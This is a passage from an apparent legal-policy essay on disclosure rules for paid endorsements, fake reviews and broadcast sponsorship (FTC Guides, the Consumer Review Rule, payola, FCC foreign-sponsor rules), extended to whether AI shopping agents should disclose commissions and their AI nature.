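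The second part of the test exempts a lot of paid praise, because the duty to disclose depends on what the audience believes in that setting. A film star in a food commercial need not disclose the fee, whether it is $1 million or a royalty on sales, because viewers assume there is one. A doctor in a television advertisement for an anti-snoring product need not disclose an ordinary fee either, but must disclose a share of the sales, because viewers would not expect it. If the company pays the same doctor to post about the product on social media, the doctor must disclose even the ordinary fee, since followers may take the post for an independent professional opinion.

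The FTC's shorter 1980 version, *Disclosure of material connections*, required connections to be "fully disclosed" and treated a material connection as one the audience doesn't reasonably expect. The FTC wrote it for recognisable commercials, but by 2009 companies were sending products to bloggers.

The 2009 revision dealt with bloggers. It also stated expressly that endorsers as well as advertisers can be liable, and that celebrities must disclose their ties to advertisers when they praise a product on a talk show or on social media. According to the FTC's announcement, the revision also removed a safe harbour that had let advertisers show a customer with spectacular results as long as they added "results not typical". Advertisers now had to state the results that consumers could generally expect.

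Trade associations objected that it was too early to apply the Guides to new media. BzzAgent, a company that ran word-of-mouth campaigns, argued that people who receive free samples and may say whatever they like about them are not endorsers. The FTC replied that the main question is whether the speaker acts independently or on behalf of the advertiser. To decide this, it looks at payment, the value of any gifts and the length of the relationship. A statement can still be an endorsement when the advertiser doesn't control the exact words, because the purpose of a sampling programme is to generate favourable talk. This would matter for AI agents, since a company that pays for an agent's recommendations will rarely control their wording.

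In 2023 the FTC made the second part of the test more precise by requiring disclosure when a "significant minority" of the audience doesn't understand or expect the connection. It also extended the definition of an endorser to people who only appear to exist, such as virtual influencers and the invented customers behind fake reviews. It clarified that a disclosure must convey the nature of a connection but not all its details, so influencers don't have to publish their fees.

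Two requests that the FTC rejected in 2023 show the limits of the material connection concept. One commenter wanted every connection disclosed. The FTC replied that silence does not deceive an audience that already expects a connection, so section 5 does not let the agency require disclosure in that case. Another commenter wanted marketers to prove that their audiences understood the connection. The FTC replied that it bears the burden of proof and cannot shift it, but conceded that finding out what an audience expects may require empirical testing.

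### Clear and conspicuous

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. It has to appear in the same medium as the claim, so a spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure, and a video that both shows and describes a product needs both a visual and a spoken one. Online, the disclosure should be unavoidable. Nothing else in the message may contradict it, and if the advertiser targets people who read only one language, the disclosure must be in that language.

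Suppose a toolmaker sends a woodworker an expensive lathe, hoping for a mention. The woodworker opens his next video by saying "The manufacturer gave me this lathe free", while the same words appear on screen in large type. This would almost certainly satisfy the disclosure rules, because viewers learn where the lathe came from before they hear him praise it.

Suppose an influencer praises a vitamin in a post and mentions the manufacturer's payment at the end of the caption. The app cuts the caption short, so followers see the praise but have to tap "more" to see the disclosure. The disclosure fails because followers can easily read the endorsement and scroll on without seeing it.

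The definition describes a result and leaves the design open. It therefore stays usable as platforms change, but advertisers cannot be certain they have complied unless they find out what people notice. The FTC puts detailed advice on wording and placement in staff guidance, which it can update more easily.

### Who is liable

The advertiser bears the heaviest duty. It should tell its endorsers to disclose the connection, check that they do, and act when they don't. These steps reduce the risk of a case but don't protect it completely. The advertiser can be liable even when the endorser is not. In one of the FTC's examples, a drug company shows a dermatologist a favourable study of an acne treatment and withholds a larger one that found no significant benefit. If the dermatologist then calls the treatment "clinically proven", only the company is liable for the claim.

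Endorsers are liable for claims they know or should know to be deceptive, and for failing to disclose their own connections to the advertiser. Advertising agencies, public relations firms and review brokers may be liable if they spread an endorsement without the necessary disclosure, or hire and direct endorsers who leave it out. An employer whose staff praise its products online should train them, but has to monitor their posts only if it asked for the posts or has reason to know about them.

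At first the FTC enforced its rules against the companies that paid for endorsements. In 2015 the department store chain Lord & Taylor gave 50 fashion influencers the same paisley dress and thousands of dollars each to post pictures of themselves in it. According to the FTC, the chain also paid the magazine *Nylon* for an article that looked like ordinary journalism. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the posts reached more than 11 million Instagram users and the dress sold out. Lord & Taylor said it had never tried to deceive anyone and had corrected the posts when the FTC raised the issue. In the settlement it promised not to misrepresent paid advertising, and it faced civil penalties only if it broke that promise.

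A year later, the FTC (2017) brought its first case against individual influencers. It charged Trevor Martin and Thomas Cassell, two well-known video gaming figures, with promoting the gambling site CSGO Lotto without revealing that they owned it. They had also paid other influencers thousands of dollars without requiring them to disclose the payments, so they were both endorsers and advertisers. Martin and Cassell paid no fine and accepted ten years of FTC oversight, according to Manatt's *FTC Settles Social Media Influencer Investigation With CSGO Lotto*. The day it announced the case, the FTC also said its staff had sent warning letters to 21 other influencers.

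Teami, which promoted its teas for weight loss, did have to pay. In 2020 the FTC alleged that celebrities had endorsed the teas on Instagram with their disclosures hidden behind the "more" link, and the case later became the model for the example in the Guides. Teami agreed to a $15.2 million judgment, most of which the FTC suspended once the company had paid $1 million. The FTC also alleged that Teami had no reliable evidence for its health claims, and it might well have sought money on that ground alone.

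### From guidance to fines

The Guides are not law, so the FTC cannot fine anyone simply for departing from them. It has to prove that the conduct was deceptive under the Act, and even then a first violation normally leads to an order to stop. Companies that break the order can currently be fined up to $53,088 per violation.

For decades the FTC got round this by going straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the Act, which allows injunctions, and asking the judge to order refunds too. In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender, that section 13(b) does not authorise courts to order repayment. The FTC can still recover money for consumers, but it usually has to win an administrative case first and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can skip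 the administrative case if the company has broken a formal trade rule.

The FTC therefore had good reason to look for other ways to obtain money. One is to pursue "penalty offenses", practices it has already condemned in a case against someone else. A company that knows about that decision and does the same thing can be fined. In October 2021 the FTC sent notices about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 companies, which made it hard for them to claim ignorance later. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* explains that each day counts as a separate violation, although courts also consider a company's culpability and ability to pay.

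The more important change was the Consumer Review Rule, which took effect in October 2024. Because it is a binding rule, the FTC can seek fines for a first violation. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) lists the practices that the FTC says it prohibits:

- writing, buying or spreading reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product;
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative;
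- letting officers, managers or employees review the company's products without disclosing their position;
- presenting a review site that the company controls as independent;
- suppressing negative reviews, for example through intimidation;
- buying fake followers or other fake signs of influence.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, based on consumer complaints and information from the companies. The letters do not establish that anyone broke the rule. The FTC soon brought cases, including one in April 2026 against TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller. Its website carried several thousand five-star reviews written by employees, and it used bots that posed as real people to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the FTC will suspend the rest once TruHeight and its two owners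 have paid $750,000, because they cannot afford the full amount.

In May the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home repair business. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that, according to the complaint, the business employed no technicians and its owner, employees and their relatives posted five-star reviews of fake local companies. The government is asking for civil penalties.

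These cases involve fabrication. The law firm Keller and Heckman points out that the Guides cover endorsements generally, while the rule deals specifically with fake reviews and testimonials. An influencer who wears and likes a dress but hides the fee for endorsing it is usually outside the rule. A first offence of hiding a material connection therefore still seldom brings a fine unless the endorser is an insider.

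### Private lawsuits and self-regulation

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can use state consumer-protection laws. Law360's *Gymshark's Paid Influencer 'Army' Hides Ad Deals, Says Suit* describes a proposed class action in a New York federal court against the sportswear company Gymshark, which allegedly paid influencers to promote its clothes without telling viewers about the payments. Suits like this can make a company pay for a first offence even if the FTC hasn't acted. But someone has to discover the payments first, and customers may then have to show that the posts influenced what they bought or what they paid.

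Industry bodies deal with some of the rest. In the United States, the industry-supported National Advertising Division examines advertisements and can refer companies that ignore it to the FTC. When trade associations asked the FTC in 2009 to leave new media to self-regulation, it answered that self-regulation works best when backed by strong law enforcement. The United Kingdom relies more heavily on an industry-funded body, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The ASA cannot fine anyone, so it publishes the names of influencers who repeatedly fail to disclose, and in 2022 it bought Instagram advertisements to warn the public about six of them.

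### How often people comply

Contracts between brands and influencers are private, so nobody can count hidden payments directly. Three large studies have instead tried to estimate compliance from the posts.

The European Commission published the broadest check in February 2024. Consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland examined the posts of 576 influencers. Almost all (97%) posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently labelled it as advertising. 38% did not use the platforms' own labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership". Some wrote "collaboration" or "partnership" instead, or thanked the brand.

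The ASA monitored 122 British influencers for three weeks in September 2020 and looked at more than 24,000 Instagram Stories, which are posts that disappear after a day. It judged that nearly a quarter of the Stories were advertising, and 35% of these ads carried a clear label.

In *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler worked on a much larger scale, collecting over 100 million Twitter posts and developing a statistical method to find sponsored posts that carried no disclosure. They estimated that 96% of sponsored posts were undisclosed. The share fell only slightly over the years they studied, even though enforcement became stricter.

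The three compliance figures (20%, 35% and 4%) do not really contradict one another. The European authorities counted people who disclosed consistently, so an influencer who labelled most advertisements but missed a few fell outside the 20%, whereas the ASA counted individual Stories. The Twitter figure depends on how well the method distinguishes a paid post from one by an enthusiastic customer, but even if half of the posts it classed as undisclosed advertising were unpaid, more than nine in ten sponsored posts would still have lacked a disclosure.

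None of the studies tested the American Guides, and the British data are old. Still, a rule that is rarely enforced and usually carries no fine for a first offence gives influencers little reason to behave better in the United States.

### Ways round the rule

Many influencers just say nothing. Others do something that looks like disclosure or move the payment to where the rule is harder to apply.

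- They use vague words. In the FTC's *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers* (2019), a brochure of practical tips, the agency's staff warn against tags such as "sp" and "collab", which many readers won't understand.
- They put the disclosure where few people look, such as a profile page or the closing credits of a talk show.
- They leave it to the platform's label. The FTC gives the example of a built-in tool that shows small white text on a pale picture for five seconds, which is easy to miss.
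- They disclose the smaller benefit. A reviewer mentions having received a 99-cent app free and omits the $50 that came with it.
- They send a gift without asking for anything in return. The FTC tried to close this gap with the lathe example, but no fixed value separates a trivial gift from a material one.
- They let an average hide the payments. Each paid review may carry a disclosure, but the product's star rating combines them with the unpaid ones. If the paid reviews noticeably raise the average, the FTC thinks people who see the rating probably need a notice as well.

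The third of these is partly the platforms' responsibility, since they design the labels. Consumer Reports (2022) asked the FTC to clarify that offering an inadequate disclosure tool may itself be deceptive or unfair. The adopted Guides list advertising agencies, review brokers and "other similar intermediaries" among those who may be liable, but not platforms.

Averages are likely to become more of a problem as people use AI agents to shop. An agent that reads 400 reviews and reports that guests like the breakfast may leave out every disclosure, even though each reviewer complied with the rules.

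### A hotel recommendation from an AI agent

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to find her a quiet hotel in Lisbon. The agent recommends one and offers to book it. The hotel's owner pays the agent's provider €12 for every booking, and the traveller doesn't know this.

Disclosing the payment would tell the traveller something new, whereas disclosing the AI would not, because she knows she is using one. In its 2016 policy statement, the FTC reasoned that people expect search engines to rank results by impartial criteria, and that leaving paid results unmarked is deceptive because knowing about the payment would affect how people use them. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent that gives a single answer, since the traveller doesn't see the hotels it passed over.

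What the provider has to do depends on what the €12 buys. The closest example in the Guides is a website that ranks headphones. If the site merely earns a commission when readers buy through its links, it has to disclose this clearly. If manufacturers pay for higher places, a notice that the site receives payments is inadequate, because the ranking is no longer what readers take it for. The same goes for any ranking method that favours sellers because of their relationship with the site. Applied to the hotel and some variations on it, the test gives these results:

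| Situation | Is the AI material? | Is the payment material? | Would a notice be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider earns a commission that doesn't affect the choice of hotel | No, the traveller knows | Yes | Yes, if she sees it before choosing |
| The commission moves the hotel up the agent's list | No | Yes | Probably not |
| An unpaid AI poses as a human travel adviser | Only if this would change her decision | There is none | Probably, if it comes at the start |
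| The hotel pays for an AI-written review by an invented guest | Yes, because nobody stayed there | Yes | No, the review itself is false |

In the last case, the AI matters because it never stayed at the hotel. A real guest might use AI to edit a review without misleading anyone about the hotel. The Consumer Review Rule already covers reviews from invented guests, whether a person or a machine wrote them, and TruHeight's bots were objectionable for much the same reason.

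With a conventional ranking, someone sets a price for a higher place, and there may be an invoice. An AI agent can favour the hotel without that arrangement, for instance if the provider has adjusted the system to increase booking revenue. Even the provider's staff may then be unable to tell whether the commission influenced a particular answer. An investigator could test this by running the same request many times with and without the commission, but would need the provider's cooperation or a legal order. The FTC has the burden of proof, so this uncertainty helps the provider.

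The provider could also argue, though not yet strongly, that everybody knows free services earn commissions. If that became true, the duty to disclose would disappear, because the test protects only audiences that don't expect the connection. But when a commenter told the FTC that video game players know influencers get games early, the FTC replied that this doesn't mean players know what a particular influencer received, which might be early access or a large sum of money. A traveller may likewise suspect that someone pays the provider without guessing that this hotel does.

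Timing the disclosure is harder. If the agent recommends a hotel and waits for the user's approval, a sentence beside the hotel's name is enough. If she has told it to book whatever it thinks best, she may first see the hotel in the confirmation email, when a disclosure can no longer affect her choice. A general notice at sign-up that the provider may earn commissions is too much like a disclosure on an influencer's profile page. The agent would probably have to stop and ask before booking a hotel that pays a commission, but many users want an agent so that they don't have to answer questions.

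For liability purposes, the hotel is the advertiser and the provider resembles the operator of the headphone site. A travel company that deploys the agent under its own brand is less able to know about the commission, and if the provider never told it, the company resembles the dermatologist who saw only the favourable study. The FTC has lately been cautious about acting against the makers of AI tools. Mondaq reports that the agency reconsidered its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing service had allegedly let subscribers generate false reviews. The FTC concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The hotel case differs because the provider itself takes the commission, whereas Rytr's alleged fault was to supply a tool that others could misuse.

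The traveller needs to be told whom the AI agent acts for, which is called principal disclosure. She believes it acts only for her, but the commission gives the provider a reason to act for the hotel too. Some lawyers and legislators would go further and impose a duty of loyalty, which could forbid such a payment even if she knew about it. Under present American law, the most likely penalty for a provider's first offence is an order to disclose such commissions in future.

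## Sponsor identification: the rules for broadcasters

Sponsorship identification rules require American broadcasters to disclose who paid, as well as that someone paid, because audiences usually can't guess the payer from a song or a news item. An influencer who discloses a fee for praising a dress hardly needs to name the payer, since followers can guess that it was the dress's maker.

Judge Walker's opinion in *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) opens with a political broadcast from October 1964. Supporters of the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater bought thirty minutes of television time for an actor named Ronald Reagan to speak for the campaign. A one-sentence stock announcement before the speech named the sponsor, a group called TV for Goldwater-Miller, and said that it was acting on Goldwater's behalf. Viewers could see who was speaking,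 and the announcement provided principal disclosure by identifying who had paid for the speech and for whose benefit.

### From the Radio Act to the payola scandal

The duty to identify sponsors is almost as old as commercial radio. The first commercial broadcast in the United States took place in 1920, and within four years hundreds of stations were competing for a limited number of frequencies (Henderson, 2025). Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission to license stations and required them to announce on air when someone else had paid for a broadcast. In 1934 this requirement became section 317 of the Communications Act.

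The original section applied only to payments that the station received. In the 1950s, record companies and promoters often paid the disc jockey instead, in cash, gifts or a share of a song's royalties, a practice known in the trade as payola. The station's owner might have received nothing and known nothing, so there was arguably nothing to announce. No federal law made payola a crime in 1959, when congressional investigators who had been looking into rigged television quiz shows turned to it. Alan Freed, the disc jockey who had done most to popularise the term "rock and roll", lost his job and later pleaded guilty to commercial bribery under New York law.

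Congress closed the gap with the *Communications Act Amendments, 1960*, which rewrote section 317 and added a separate duty to report payments, now section 507 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 508). The amendments also made it a crime to rig a quiz show.

Since 1960, the duty has applied to "any money, service or other valuable consideration" that a station receives or is promised, directly or indirectly. There is no minimum amount. Unlike the FTC, the FCC doesn't have to consider whether the payment would matter to the audience or surprise it. This makes the rule much easier to apply, but it also covers some payments that no listener would care about.

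Congress made some exceptions. In an example from the congressional report on the 1960 bill, a record company may give a station a free copy of a song to play on air without an announcement. But if the company sends 50 or 100 copies on the understanding that the station will play the record, the station has received more than the material it broadcasts and has to make an announcement. The FCC has long accepted that an ordinary commercial identifies its sponsor if it names the company or the product, so nobody has to announce that a soap company paid for a soap advertisement. For programmes on politics and controversial issues, the FCC can require an announcement even if the supplier gave the station nothing except the programme itself.

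### How word of a payment should reach the audience

Take a three-minute item about knee replacements on a local station's evening news. In this invented case, a private hospital group pays a freelance producer $8,000 to feature its surgeon. The producer makes the item for a production company, which supplies it to the station. The law then imposes these duties:

1. Before the broadcast, the hospital group and the freelance producer must each report the payment, for example to the production company.
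2. The production company must tell the station whatever it knows about the payment.
3. The station must use "reasonable diligence" to find out about payments from its employees and from the people it deals with directly.
4. The station must announce, when the item airs, that the hospital group paid.

If the hospital group had paid the station's own news editor, both would have had to tell the station. The FCC explains that the law requires both payer and recipient to report the payment so that the station can make its announcement. Either can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both, for failing to report. A proper sponsor credit in the programme also counts as the report, so a producer who includes one need not report separately.

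The chain of disclosure is weakest at the start, because the production company has to pass on only what it knows. If the hospital group and the producer both keep quiet, it has nothing to pass on. The station asks whether anyone paid for the item, the production company, knowing of no payment, says no, and the item is broadcast as news. Viewers assume that a journalist chose the surgeon on merit. The hospital group and the producer have committed a crime, but the production company and the station have broken no rule. Only the two who would be prosecuted for hiding the payment could reveal it. Medical ghostwriting went unreported for a similar reason.

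Disclosure can also fail inside the station. The sales department may not tell the newsroom about a payment, or nobody may ask the production company about payments. Under the 1960 Act, the FCC can fine a station simply for failing to use reasonable diligence, so a station cannot protect itself by staying ignorant.

It is less clear how hard a station must try to identify its sponsor. The dispute in *Loveday v. FCC* (1983) was over whether a group that supplied broadcast material about smoking had ties to the tobacco industry. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *NAB v. FCC*, the station had an undocumented report of a link and an undocumented denial from the group. The FCC and the appeals court agreed that the station didn't need to inquire further. A station can therefore name its immediate sponsor correctly and still leave the audience unaware of the principal behind that sponsor.

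The FCC expects stations to take more care where the temptation to accept payola is greater. Its Enforcement Bureau, in *In the Matter of iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026), repeats its view that a station whose playlist feeds the record charts has to be more careful than an all-news station. Having employees sign statements promising not to take payola may not be enough for a chart station.

### Settlements from 2005 to 2026

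Payola continued after 1960, often through independent promoters who acted as middlemen between record companies and stations. The largest clean-up came from Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, who used state law to demand internal documents from the big record companies. In the emails he obtained, promotion staff offered trips and electronics to the people who chose the music, sometimes disguising these gifts as prizes for listeners' contests. In one email, an employee of a Sony label asked what it would take to get the band Audioslave on a station that week. Companies also bought blocks of advertising time, often overnight, and filled them with a song to push it up the charts.

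| Date | Company | Authority | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Sony BMG | New York attorney general | $10 million |
| November 2005 | Warner Music | New York attorney general | $5 million |
| May 2006 | Universal Music | New York attorney general | $12 million |
| June 2006 | EMI | New York attorney general | $3.75 million |
| October 2006 | CBS Radio | New York attorney general | $2 million |
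| December 2006 | Entercom | New York attorney general | $4.25 million |
| April 2007 | Entercom, Clear Channel, CBS Radio and Citadel | FCC | $12.5 million in total |
| May 2020 | Sinclair | FCC | $48 million, including two other matters |
| July 2026 | iHeartMedia | FCC | None |

The FCC acted after Spitzer had done most of the investigating. In its 2007 consent decrees, which are negotiated settlements with the force of an order, Entercom paid $4 million, Clear Channel $3.5 million, CBS Radio $3 million and Citadel $2 million. None admitted wrongdoing. They promised to keep closer track of their dealings with record companies, and in a separate agreement they offered 4,200 hours of airtime to independent and local musicians. The payments were small for companies of that size, and the emails were probably the more serious punishment.

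Sinclair's case concerned news, and the money went to the broadcaster itself. The Huntsman Cancer Foundation paid Sinclair for stories about the Utah cancer institute it raises money for. Sinclair stations ran some of them during local newscasts, as 60- or 90-second items that looked like ordinary reporting, and others as half-hour programmes. In December 2017 the FCC proposed a fine of about $13.4 million for more than 1,700 broadcasts in 2016 without proper sponsor identification. Sinclair blamed human error. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the fine was too low.

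The case ended in May 2020, when Sinclair agreed to pay $48 million, which the FCC described as the largest civil penalty a broadcaster had ever paid it. The payment also settled separate investigations into what Sinclair had told the FCC about its failed purchase of Tribune Media and into its negotiations with cable and satellite companies, so it is unknown how much of the money was for failing to disclose the sponsor of the cancer stories. A viewer who saw one of those stories in 2016 would have waited more than three years for the settlement.

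The most recent payola case again involves Clear Channel, now called iHeartMedia. In January 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn told the FCC that stations were offering musicians more airplay in return for free concerts, a practice sometimes called "showola" (FCC, 2026). A week later, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau warned stations that keeping such an agreement secret would break the payola rules. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, then wrote to iHeartMedia about a country music festival in Austin. In the letter, which RadioInsight published, Carr asked whether the company was secretly making musicians choose between their full fee and favourable airplay.

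iHeartMedia denied it. Musicians play short sets at its festivals for the publicity, the company replied, and airplay is "simply not part of the equation". After two rounds of questions, the Bureau and the company signed a consent decree in July 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *iHeartMedia settles FCC ‘payola’ probe at its live music events* reports that it includes neither a fine nor an admission of liability. The broadcasting lawyer Oxenford (2026), in *FCC Consent Decree With iHeart Discusses how Exchanging Airplay for Discounts*, notes that the FCC did not even identify any specific conduct that broke a rule.

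The decree is more interesting for the records it requires. For its biggest events, and for its concerts in ten named cities, iHeartMedia must tell the FCC:

- which artists it invited and which of them agreed to perform;
- whether it paid them, and how much;
- how much airplay they received in the three months before and after.

A station naturally plays more of an artist who is about to appear at its festival, so a rise in airplay is weak evidence by itself. But the FCC could check whether unpaid performers gained more airplay than paid ones, or whether artists who declined an invitation lost airplay, so it would no longer depend entirely on someone confessing. The public will get much less information. iHeartMedia has to publish a list of the performers, with a statement that an artist "may experience a natural increase in airplay" around the event. The same statement covers every artist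 on the list, so a listener can't use it to learn why a particular song is playing. The company must still announce on air any actual exchange of airplay for a performance.

### Foreign governments and the duty to ask

In the 2010s, journalists reported that China and Russia were getting programmes onto American stations without listeners knowing the source. An arm of the Chinese government had used a subsidiary to lease almost all the airtime of a station near Washington, D.C., and Russia was paying middlemen to place its state media. Stations had to name the sponsor but not disclose its ties to a foreign state, so they could comply by naming a company with an unremarkable American name.

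In 2021 the FCC unanimously adopted a new rule for leased airtime, meaning blocks of time that someone else pays to fill. If a foreign government or its agent had provided the programme, the station had to say so on air. To find out, it had to take five steps:

1. tell the lessee (the party leasing the time) about the disclosure rule;
2. ask whether the lessee was a foreign government or the agent of one;
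3. ask whether anyone further back in the production or distribution of the programme was;
4. look up the lessee in the Justice Department's register of foreign agents and in the FCC's own reports on foreign media outlets;
5. keep a record of all this.

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's main trade group, challenged only the requirement to check official sources. In July 2022 the appeals court ruled for the NAB. The statute requires a station to be diligent in obtaining information "from" its employees and the people it deals with directly. Judge Walker concluded that this imposes "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation". Congress had chosen the sources, and the FCC could not use its general rulemaking power to add two more.

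Rosenworcel (2022), in *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Statement on Foreign Sponsorship ID Circuit Court Decision*, responded for the FCC that the public's right to know who is seeking its support is a long-standing principle of broadcasting. The Yale Journal on Regulation commentary objected on legal grounds that Congress wrote the diligence clause in 1960 with bribed disc jockeys in mind, and may have meant to set a minimum that the FCC was free to add to. It also said that relying on the honesty of sponsors who may be fronts for a foreign government is hazardous.

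The commentary is persuasive about the danger, but the lost check would have caught fewer people than it implies. A search of the Justice Department's register would have missed agents who had never registered, so it would mainly have exposed those who had registered and then hidden their status from a radio station. Still, the check would have taken a few minutes, and it was the only one of the five steps that did not depend on the lessee's answers or the station's own notes.

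In June 2024 the FCC replaced the check, by a three-to-two vote along party lines, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Sets New Deadline for Foreign Sponsorship Compliance*. A station can now document its inquiries in one of two ways. It can certify in writing that it made them and ask the lessee for a written certification too, or it can ask the lessee to search the official sources for its own name and send a screenshot of the results. Either way, the station has met its duty once it has asked, even if the lessee refuses to answer or lies.

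The FCC also extended the rule to paid public service announcements and to advertisements about political issues. It left out commercials for products and services, as well as candidates' own advertisements, which other laws already cover.

The NAB sued again. In its request to suspend the rule, it argued that stations would have to question the parties to thousands of leases, the vast majority of which had no possible connection to a foreign government. It also objected under the First Amendment that an issue group had to follow the new procedure to broadcast a message that a candidate could broadcast without it. In August 2025 the appeals court rejected the whole challenge. Henderson accepted that the rule treated speakers differently according to what they said, and that the FCC had found no case of covert foreign money behind issue advertisements or public service announcements. But she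 reasoned that the FCC had ample evidence of hidden foreign programming in general, and that the rule put little burden on stations. They "must ask the right questions, not require the right answers", she wrote, and they could do so with a one-page form or a request for a screenshot.

Part of her reasoning depends on the medium. A broadcaster holds a licence to use a scarce public resource, and the government can attach conditions to that licence, including disclosure. A company that sends emails or runs a website holds no such licence, so a similar duty on it would need a different justification.

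The FCC first acted five years ago, but stations had little to do under the revised procedure until this year, and they still cannot be required to look up a sponsor's name. The FCC (2026) delayed compliance twice before applying the procedure to leases that stations sign or renew from 7 June 2026. For issue advertisements and paid public service announcements, compliance may be delayed for up to two more years, according to *FCC Further Delays But Only In Part Broadcasters Obligations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

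### Coase's objection

The economist Ronald Coase thought the campaign against payola was misguided. In *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (1979), he argued that airplay normally has a price because it is valuable to whoever sells the record. Music publishers had been paying performers to sing their songs since the nineteenth century. The leading publishers had repeatedly tried to stop the practice, mainly because competing for singers this way cost them money. In the 1950s, small record companies used payola to get rock and roll on the air, and the established music business wanted payola banned. Coase also doubted that listeners suffered much, because a station that played bad records for money would lose the audience that made it worth paying.

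The law, however, does not ban payment. A station may take a record company's money to play a song, provided it announces that the company paid. Coase's supporters can answer that this requirement works as a ban, because hardly any record company will pay for airplay if the payment is announced. But that answer partly undermines itself, because if naming the payer destroys most of the airplay's value, the company was largely paying for listeners, or the people who compile the charts, to believe that the station had chosen the song freely.

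Later events also weaken Coase's argument about incumbents. The record companies that settled with Spitzer in 2005 and 2006 were the four largest in the world. Payola may have helped small companies in 1955, but by 2005 the big ones could outbid them. That doesn't refute his historical account, and an open market in airplay might have worked differently from a secret one.

Coase's case is strongest for music. A listener can decide whether a song is good without knowing who paid for it. But a viewer of a news item about a cancer hospital can't judge the hospital that way, and relies on the journalist having had no reason to flatter it. The audience for a political broadcast has the same problem when a government is secretly behind it. If Congress had been concerned only with songs, Coase might well have been right that the rule was more trouble than it was worth.

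### Design features of the sponsorship rules

The chain of reporting is the most useful part of these rules. Unlike the medical journals' rules, section 507 starts with the people who made the deal and subjects both to a criminal penalty. It also requires intermediaries to pass on what they know, so a payer can't escape the rule just by adding one. A similar chain would be possible wherever several companies are behind one message, as the provider and the deployer of an AI agent often are.

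The duty to inquire means that a station gains nothing by not knowing about a payment. But the station has to ask only its employees and the people it deals with directly, and its duty ends once they have answered. Since 2022 this limit has been a matter of law, not just lax practice. A legislature that wanted recipients of information to check it against a public register would have to say so in the statute.

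The 2024 written certifications are a modest improvement on simply asking. They won't stop someone determined to lie, but a lie in a signed document is much easier to prove later than one told in an unrecorded phone call.

The announcement is better than a journal's acknowledgements because it reaches the audience during the broadcast and contains a name. But the name may mean nothing to anyone. "Paid for by Citizens for Better Roads" would be an adequate announcement even if the group's only member were an asphalt company.

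## Whether concealed AI agents raise the same problem

The older rules all deal with people who hide behind other people. Anyone who wants similar rules for AI agents has to show that hiding an agent does comparable harm. The argument runs like this:

1. Recipients would act differently if they knew.
2. Concealment disables checks that recipients, supervisors and courts could otherwise apply.
3. Disclosure restores those checks.
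4. It does so at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises are true, there is a good case for a legal duty to disclose. But the premises are not equally strong for AI disclosure and principal disclosure.

### Whether recipients would act differently

The best-known evidence on hidden sponsors comes from an experiment that Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. They sent 503 American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 took part. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low rigour and named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health, or named no funder. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) reports that doctors were less willing to believe and act on a company's trial, however rigorous it was.

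This worried Kesselheim's team, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder. But the doctors may have been right. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that readers can't see withheld data, unpublished failures or ghostwriting, so they may reasonably trust a trial less if these problems are more common among trials of its kind.

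The experiment has two weaknesses. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, which probably made them pay more attention to the funder than usual. The industry-funded summaries also mentioned the lead author's financial tie to the company, as NEJM's summary for clinicians notes, so the funding alone may not explain the result.

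Two later experiments concealed their purpose from participants and did not find the effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one real abstract each. Naming the company that had funded the trial changed their confidence in its conclusions by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, although the study was designed to detect only a large effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial. The psychiatrists rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with a funding disclosure and 4.76 without one. They strongly agreed that a company can influence a study's results, but apparently did not apply this general belief to the summary. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for hidden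 sponsors, but only if recipients notice the disclosure and think about it.

None of these doctors was dealing with an AI. The closest test of AI disclosure is *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,905 people played five economic games online for real money. In each pair, ChatGPT could make decisions for one of the players, who still kept the winnings. The other player chose what to do if the partner decided and what to do if ChatGPT did. In a game of trust, 74% trusted a human and 62% trusted ChatGPT. When ChatGPT decided, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, offers fell by about 6%.

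Other participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT would decide, and they behaved much as people did towards humans. This is direct evidence about concealment and supports premise 1, at least for simple games between strangers.

Premise 1 alone can't justify a duty to disclose. The bakeries' buyer would also act differently if told the lowest price Keller would accept, and nobody thinks Keller has to reveal it. Negotiators may keep many important facts to themselves. A duty to disclose needs a further reason, such as that the recipient is relying on a false belief or has lost some protection.

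### The checks that concealment disables

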